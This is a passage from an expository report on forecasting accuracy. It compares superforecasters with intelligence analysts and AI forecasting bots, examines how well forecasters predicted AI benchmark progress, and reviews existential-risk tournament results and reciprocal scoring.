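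The evidence for it is a comparison with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified market in which government analysts traded on many of the same questions. Goldstein and colleagues found that in the third year the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. That method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and several dozen superforecasters, using the kind of weighting and pushing described above, so the result does not compare superforecasters alone with analysts.

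The two sides also combined their opinions differently, and this seems to account for most of the margin. The Good Judgment Project ran its own prediction market for volunteers without security clearances, and there their lead over the classified market mostly disappeared. A market needs many active traders before its price reflects what they know, and the classified market may have had too few. Nobody polled the analysts and ran their answers through the project's formula, so it is unknown how accurate they would have been.

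In the fourth year, though, a market of only superforecasters did about as well as the project's best aggregation formula, which suggests that good enough traders can make up for a weaker method of combining opinions.

Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the wider literature in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple statistical models, but surprisingly little evidence that they beat domain experts. In their view, nobody has shown that superforecasters outperform analysts who have classified information. Even the classified market is a poor test of expertise, because it covered a wide range of subjects and most analysts specialise in one. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have no special knowledge of the eurozone.

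Volunteers using public information were about as accurate as cleared analysts when both groups used the same method, and clearly more accurate when the volunteers used a better one. For an agency that wants good probabilities, a cheap way of polling people and combining their forecasts may be worth more than additional classified information.

But analysts mostly write reports and seldom trade. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had analysts read reports and judge what probabilities the wording implied. The classified market was more accurate than the reports, and reading a report did not, on average, make the reader's own forecasts more accurate. A published reply, *Too soon to tell*, objected that the comparison was unequal because the market's traders had chosen to take part and could update their forecasts. Better evidence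 would have to come from the agencies, but Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that US intelligence does not systematically score its own estimates. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe how the agencies also struggled to adopt the market and the ACE methods.

### How accuracy falls with distance

The table of Brier scores also shows that forecasts are much less accurate further from the event. Superforecasters' error was 0.035 in a question's last week and 0.125 in its first, more than three times as high. Untrained people working alone started at 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people were in the last, so their skill roughly made up for not having the news that arrived in between.

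ACE questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest in the first two years lasted 418. The tournament therefore gives no direct evidence about forecasts five or ten years ahead, which many decisions about catastrophic risk depend on. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters may also be well calibrated at long range only because they stay close to the historical average.

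### How a forecasting bot works

A forecasting bot is a large language model plus code, which forecasters call a scaffold, that feeds it information and processes its answers. The bot first has to find out what has happened since the model's training data ended. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date.

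The model then uses this material to estimate a probability. Metaculus runs simple bots as a baseline, which are prompted to state the time left before the question closes, the outcome if nothing changes, and a brief scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, which is much the same advice the Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers.

Because a model can give different answers to the same question, most good bots run each question several times, often on models from different companies, and take the average or median. Some then correct the result with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by one number and adds another, both estimated from past questions. The multiplier has the same effect as the power *a* in the Good Judgment Project's formula. Many bots also keep their forecasts between a set minimum and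 maximum, since one misread web page can otherwise produce a confident mistake that erases a season's gains.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, gives some idea of how much each part of a forecasting system adds. Platt scaling improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots beat their underlying models used alone by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's scale. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold improved scores by about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Prize-winning bots called a language model about 28 times per question, and the others about 7 times. The top fifteen winners spent around $1.40 on each question.

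### Bots against the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on two kinds of question. A program generates the first kind from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflict. The second kind comes from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often concerns one-off events. The institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

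In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and the best model scored 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from platforms and markets.

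The human baseline is the weak point of the comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and has since estimated how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the result in *Not So Fast*. It objected to the old baseline and argued that an AI that follows market prices will copy the market's overreactions. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but both points are fair. A bot that copies a good market will score well on questions taken from that market without adding any information.

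Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments deal with both problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answer some of the same new questions as the bots at the same time. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that no bot can copy them. It then picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions and compares the two teams' combined forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what actually happened to the professionals' probability, so zero means the teams were level. If the professionals gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 72%, the bots score −10.5.

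| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the last of these, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap was 20 points, which means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did on a typical question. The bots' scores had shown no clear trend over the first four seasons.

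The tie is consistent with a modest difference either way, since *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4 for the spring score, based on 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The best individual professionals kept an edge, and in the summer four of the ten finished ahead of every bot. Averaging in weak forecasters didn't help the bots, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

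De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. FutureEval therefore compares AI systems working alone with professionals who may have AI help.

AI systems have also started to win open contests. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and bots answer about fifty questions a season. AI systems took the top two places in the summer cup, which ended in September, and no AI had won the cup before. A contest of fifty questions with hundreds of entrants rewards luck as well as skill, and de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. These results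 are weaker evidence than FutureEval, but they agree with it. Good Judgment's other argument, that the Metaculus professionals had won every season "by a large margin", fits the 2024 and 2025 contests but not the two since.

### Why tests on past events mislead

Some earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters were wrong or unproven, mostly because of how researchers tested it. New questions take months to resolve, so researchers may instead run a backtest, in which they give a model questions from last year and score it the same day. A backtest works only if the model has no access to the answers.

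The answer can leak through the model's training data, which may include news from after the event, or through its search tool, which may return a page that still shows its old date after someone has updated it. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a measured 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know.

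Small leaks matter because the AI systems' leads over human forecasters are small. One system scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111, and its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks had turned an average score into a perfect one on 3% of the questions, they would account for the whole lead. Another system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. It led only after the researchers had recalibrated its forecasts but not the crowd's, and it did not lead on a different set of questions.

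FutureEval avoids leakage because nobody knows the answers when the bots forecast. Backtests are still useful for choosing between two versions of the same bot, but an evaluator should give little weight to a claim of superhuman accuracy based on a backtest.

### What cheap forecasts change

Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At $1.40 a question, a good bot could answer a thousand questions for about $1,400, and do it again the next week. A ministry that could not afford a panel for each early warning sign could use bots to follow hundreds of them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already presents forecasts from three AI companies, with their reasoning, alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community.

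Until recently, a human forecasting panel could justify its funding by beating a historical average. Funders should now ask what a panel adds to an AI forecast that costs almost nothing. On short-range world events, it may add very little accuracy. People may still be worth paying to write good questions, persuade officials, or supply the forecasts and market prices that some bots rely on, but those benefits need separate evidence because the accuracy record no longer provides it.

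Making forecasts cheaper does not make forecasts of rare catastrophes easier to check. AI progress has also been unusually hard for both people and bots to predict. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to thought that AI was improving at conditional forecasts but still trailed top superforecasters.

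A correct conditional forecast can still mislead people about a policy's effect. Suppose forecasters expect more deaths from an epidemic if a government closes its borders than if it doesn't. They may be right because governments close borders when an outbreak is already severe, even if closing them saves lives. To isolate the effect of the policy, a forecaster has to hold fixed the other factors that influence both the decision and the outcome. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 1,024 combinations to consider, too many for a human panel but manageable for a bot. At least one company already tries something like this, but no studies show how well it works.

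Causal forecasts are difficult to test because nobody can rerun an epidemic with the borders open instead of closed. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv* to test them, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. They can then compare an AI's forecasts with the effects of the change. Skill at forecasting in the game may not carry over to real policy.

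## Checking accuracy on questions about AI

Funders wanted forecasts about AI more than about any other subject, but the record of those forecasts is short. Most of the resolved questions are about the score the best AI system would reach by a given date on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). They come from a few contests and surveys, whose participants differed considerably in background and outlook.

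### The first contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned some of the earliest scored forecasts about AI in 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money to predict the best results on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

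The forecasters expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they predicted on a benchmark that tests image classifiers against deliberate attempts to fool them.

Steinhardt had also underestimated the language models, and in 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June. The Metaculus crowd did best and Steinhardt came a close second, both with well-calibrated ranges. The original Hypermind forecasters came last, mainly because they again underestimated MMLU scores. The better forecasters had apparently learned from the first year's errors, although two benchmarks are weak evidence.

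### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 people, about half superforecasters and half domain experts, and gave them 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some questions would resolve within a few years and others not until 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagree about catastrophic risks can change each other's minds, and whether those who are more accurate on near-term questions are also more likely to be right about distant ones.

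Participants first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters then discussed the questions online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. After that, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again before submitting new individual forecasts. People typically spent dozens of hours on this. The organisers rewarded accuracy, and according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* they also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

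By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The last row refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

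| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and the superforecasters' were lower on every question. Under the cost-loss rule, an official who thought it worth preparing for olympiad-level AI at any probability above 5% would have prepared if relying on the experts' forecast but not if relying on the superforecasters'.

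Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The experts' forecasts on climate technology help to explain why they did better on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

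The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the recent trend in a straight line. Individual superforecasters and experts beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin, but they did not beat either rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

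The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend line. On these questions, several thousand hours of skilled work produced forecasts about as accurate as simple spreadsheet calculations. The participants' written reasoning may have been more valuable than their forecasts, but accuracy scores don't measure it.

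### Year-ahead surveys

Forecasts with short deadlines can be checked sooner. Around the end of 2024, Sage, which makes Fatebook, used its AI Digest site to collect forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most of the 421 participants came through social media and the site's newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were therefore much more likely than the 2022 superforecasters to expect fast progress.

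| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
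| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting levels, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped.

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on a third, and 20 points too low on Cybench. On OSWorld, Epoch AI first judged the forecast fairly close, but it later raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the forecast was about 13 points too low. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast. Forecasters expected public concern about AI to be more than three times its actual level.

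The forecasters did no better on OpenAI's official ratings of its models' risk, which run from low to critical in several areas. The survey included a question on whether each grade would rise. The median forecast of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three grades rose. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The weapons forecast was low partly because many forecasters focused on whether AI could devise a truly new threat, which they argued it would struggle to do. But the grade would also rise if a model gave real help to someone with basic training, which is what happened.

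Participants could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges would have contained it. The actual share was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions in the table was a little under 80%, but forecasters tended to miss on the same questions, so their revenue ranges were much less reliable than that average suggests.

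Some individual forecasters overestimated benchmark scores where the crowd did not. Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on AI forecasting and now works at METR, came third in the survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had answered a week before the o3 announcement. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was too low. She noted that this reversed the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

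AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers subjects including benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The answers are due at the end of December 2026.

Within two months, one of Cotra's own forecasts for that date looked too low. It concerned METR's 50% time horizon, an estimate of the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is the time human experts take. In January 2026 the longest horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By February a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true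 figure would pass 100 hours by December, though by then it might be impossible to measure.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to replace one-off contests with a continuous record of forecasts. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP is surveying AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. *Wave 2* (2025) reports on the August and September 2025 round, in which 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers.

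Because the institute asks the same people repeatedly, it can see who changes their mind and when, and compare each person's early answers with later events. A few questions are settled by what panellists will think in future rather than by an outside event. On those, a forecaster scores well by predicting the panel's opinion, whether or not the panel is right. The institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that the post had misdescribed one of these questions.

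Two questions with early answers give a first idea of the panel's accuracy.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast AI's best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast.

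That miss was smaller than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section had only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. On a test that short, each problem is worth nearly 7 percentage points, and a model with a true success rate of one in three could easily score from 20% to 45%. The median was still too low, but by perhaps two or three problems.

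The second question was about METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds four times in five. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

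The question is about the longest horizon by the end of December, so the answer can't fall below 3 hours 6 minutes unless METR revises its measurements. It will probably be much higher. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months after 8 May, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year, more than three times what any of the groups expected.

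### Why forecasters missed

The time-horizon forecasts look like an extrapolation from an outdated trend. METR's older estimate was that horizons double every seven months. There are about 8.4 months between 20 April and the end of December, so a horizon of 1.5 hours growing at that pace would reach

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours,

which is the experts' median. Yet *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At tenfold growth the same sum gives about 7.5 hours. Panellists may have reached their answers in other ways, and the older pace wasn't an absurd choice, since that analysis itself expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. But anyone who relied on the long-run trend was assuming that the slowdown had already come.

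Slow updating of this sort comes partly from a habit that is usually good. The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, which works for coups and elections because next year usually resembles last year. The tournament's no-change rule did well for the same reason. For something that multiplies every year, a forecaster has to extrapolate the growth rate instead, and even this can give too low a forecast when growth speeds up. Many participants in the 2025 survey expected the AI companies' revenue to double or triple. They had also been given an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times in the year, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, so tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

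Forecasters can also react too strongly to news. Forecasts of the top FrontierMath score made before o3 appeared were well below the eventual score, and those made afterwards were slightly above it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found it plausible that 50% horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. The best model had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, although horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210.

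*AI 2027* was further off. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had just scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's fast-growth curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The model that METR measured in May 2026 still had an 80% horizon under four hours.

Generalist forecasters and broad expert panels have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, while people who follow the field closely and expect rapid change have guessed both too high and too low. Forecasts of outcomes outside the laboratory have also missed in both directions, with the 2025 survey far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Raising every AI forecast to correct for underestimation would therefore have made the SWE-bench and public-opinion forecasts worse.

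### What the benchmarks add to the error

Forecasters answering a benchmark question have to predict both how capable AI will be and how somebody will measure it. Wrong predictions about measurement caused several of the misses.

Some forecasters gave low answers on Cybench because they expected AI companies to avoid publicising their models' hacking skills, but the companies published the results anyway. Others expected SWE-bench scores to approach 90% because companies trained hard for that test. But Epoch AI found that all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, which was below the median forecast of 88%. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above the maximum possible score of 1.82.

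Benchmarks also change. The developers of OSWorld replaced most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live web pages. The final RE-Bench figure covers five of the seven problems. OpenAI measured o3 at about 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, measured 18.7%. Forecasters who started from OpenAI's figure were therefore relying on different tests from those used to score their forecasts.

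The time horizon has a similar problem. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that its set had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. By February the set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the newest model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that model's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

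The human times are uncertain too, since METR had to estimate some of them without any successful human attempt. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. May's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes could then be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours, so the difference between a median of 3 hours and one of 3.5 means very little.

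Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. A trend line that passes through the easy stretch can make progress look faster than it was.

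All of this matters a great deal to a funder who wants to know when AI will transform research, but little to someone predicting METR's next number, because METR's method determines that number. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Sarma and colleagues add that the best systems often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years. A five-year question about a benchmark may therefore resolve long after the benchmark has stopped measuring progress among the best systems.

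### How far a few questions can rank forecasters

The tournament and the panel are both partly meant to find people whose judgement on AI deserves extra weight. The results of the four tournament questions seem to favour the experts strongly. On every question, the experts gave what happened a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the questions were independent, multiplying these factors would give a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

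But the four results weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models drove all of them. If they amounted to a single event, the evidence would be closer to the average ratio, a little under 3 to 1. That would justify giving the experts somewhat more weight on questions about AI benchmarks, but not ignoring the superforecasters.

A simple formula shows how quickly correlation uses up evidence. Suppose one forecaster's advantage over another on any question has a correlation *r* with their advantage on each of the others. Then *n* questions carry as much information as

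*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The 2025 survey had ten questions with answers. If *r* were 0.5, they would be worth about 1.8 independent questions. With a hundred questions the figure would be 1.98, and it could never exceed 2. Adding more benchmarks for the same year does almost nothing to separate the skilled from the lucky.

In the 2025 rankings, three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Three people guessing independently would all land in the top tenth about one time in a thousand. But colleagues who share a view of AI progress are more like one forecaster entering three times, and a single guesser lands in the top tenth one time in ten. The group's strong results are therefore mildly encouraging evidence about its judgement over one year. In the same survey, people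 who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance.

In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the chance of human extinction, so short-run scores can't settle the disagreement about extinction. The next set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. The panel may provide evidence sooner, because it will run for three years and asks about hiring, data centres and scientific discovery as well as benchmarks. The institute hopes to find its most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe. It will learn more from people who forecast several of these subjects well in more than one year than from whoever best predicts the results of the next coding test.

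## Handling forecasts that cannot yet be scored

The forecasts that matter most for catastrophic risk are about events that are decades away, have never happened or lack an agreed definition. Human extinction caused by AI is the extreme case. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave it a 3% chance by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Nobody can score those forecasts before 2100, because an earlier extinction would leave no one to do it.

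Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group's forecast was better. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. That is a ratio of 1.03 to 1, so someone who initially trusted the two groups equally should end up about 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive are easier to check in principle, because many people now alive may see it. But people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and a forecast of 2050 can't be scored in time to help an official who must decide in 2027.

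### What the tournament's long-run forecasts were

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it give these median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
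|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for nuclear war was about seven times as high. People who gave a high risk for one danger also tended to give high risks for the others. Since evidence about AI has little bearing on nuclear war, this suggests that general outlook explains part of the gap.

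The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, versus a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been those who already took the subject seriously.

Few participants changed their minds, even though they were rewarded for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence methodically. They think participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome was likely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range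 ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The debate may have failed partly because of its format. Participants described written exchanges with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, in which a reply could take more than a week. The tournament therefore does not show whether conversation would have done better.

Much of the disagreement about AI seems to be about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Under the new assumption, they put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts went from 2% by 2100 to 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200. The gap between the groups shrank from ninefold to sixfold for 2100, and to little more than twofold for 2200. The comparison is rough because only about 20 experts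 answered and the follow-up asked about extinction from any cause.

### Whether short-run accuracy helps to choose between them

The tournament's short-run scores are little help in judging forecasts that cannot yet be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute found that these scores were almost uncorrelated with people's long-run risk estimates, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

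Short-run and long-run skill may still be related. Participants' accuracy varied little, and some of that variation was due to chance. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. But officials can't yet use the groups' records to decide which is more credible.

### Reciprocal scoring

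Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with another group's judgement. An organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two groups that work separately, asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and awards larger prizes for closer predictions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that this rewards honest effort, because forecasters who expect the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning one that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

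The method depends on that expectation, as an example from the paper shows. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, only 500 million can win.

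Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies. The first used questions with checkable answers. People randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. In the second, two groups of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The researchers told them to assume that each policy took effect at once and nothing else changed, so that they would not treat the policy as a sign of how bad the epidemic already was. The two groups produced similar rankings, which the researchers judged to be sound in hindsight.

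Neither study shows that the method works for forecasts a century ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it could still save a great many lives even if it improved only forecasts one to five years ahead.

Reciprocal scoring fails when people expect the other group to be wrong. Someone who believes the risk is 3% but expects the others to say 0.4% does best by answering 0.4%. Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore evidence that only they have seen. To counter this, the researchers propose large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But larger teams don't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

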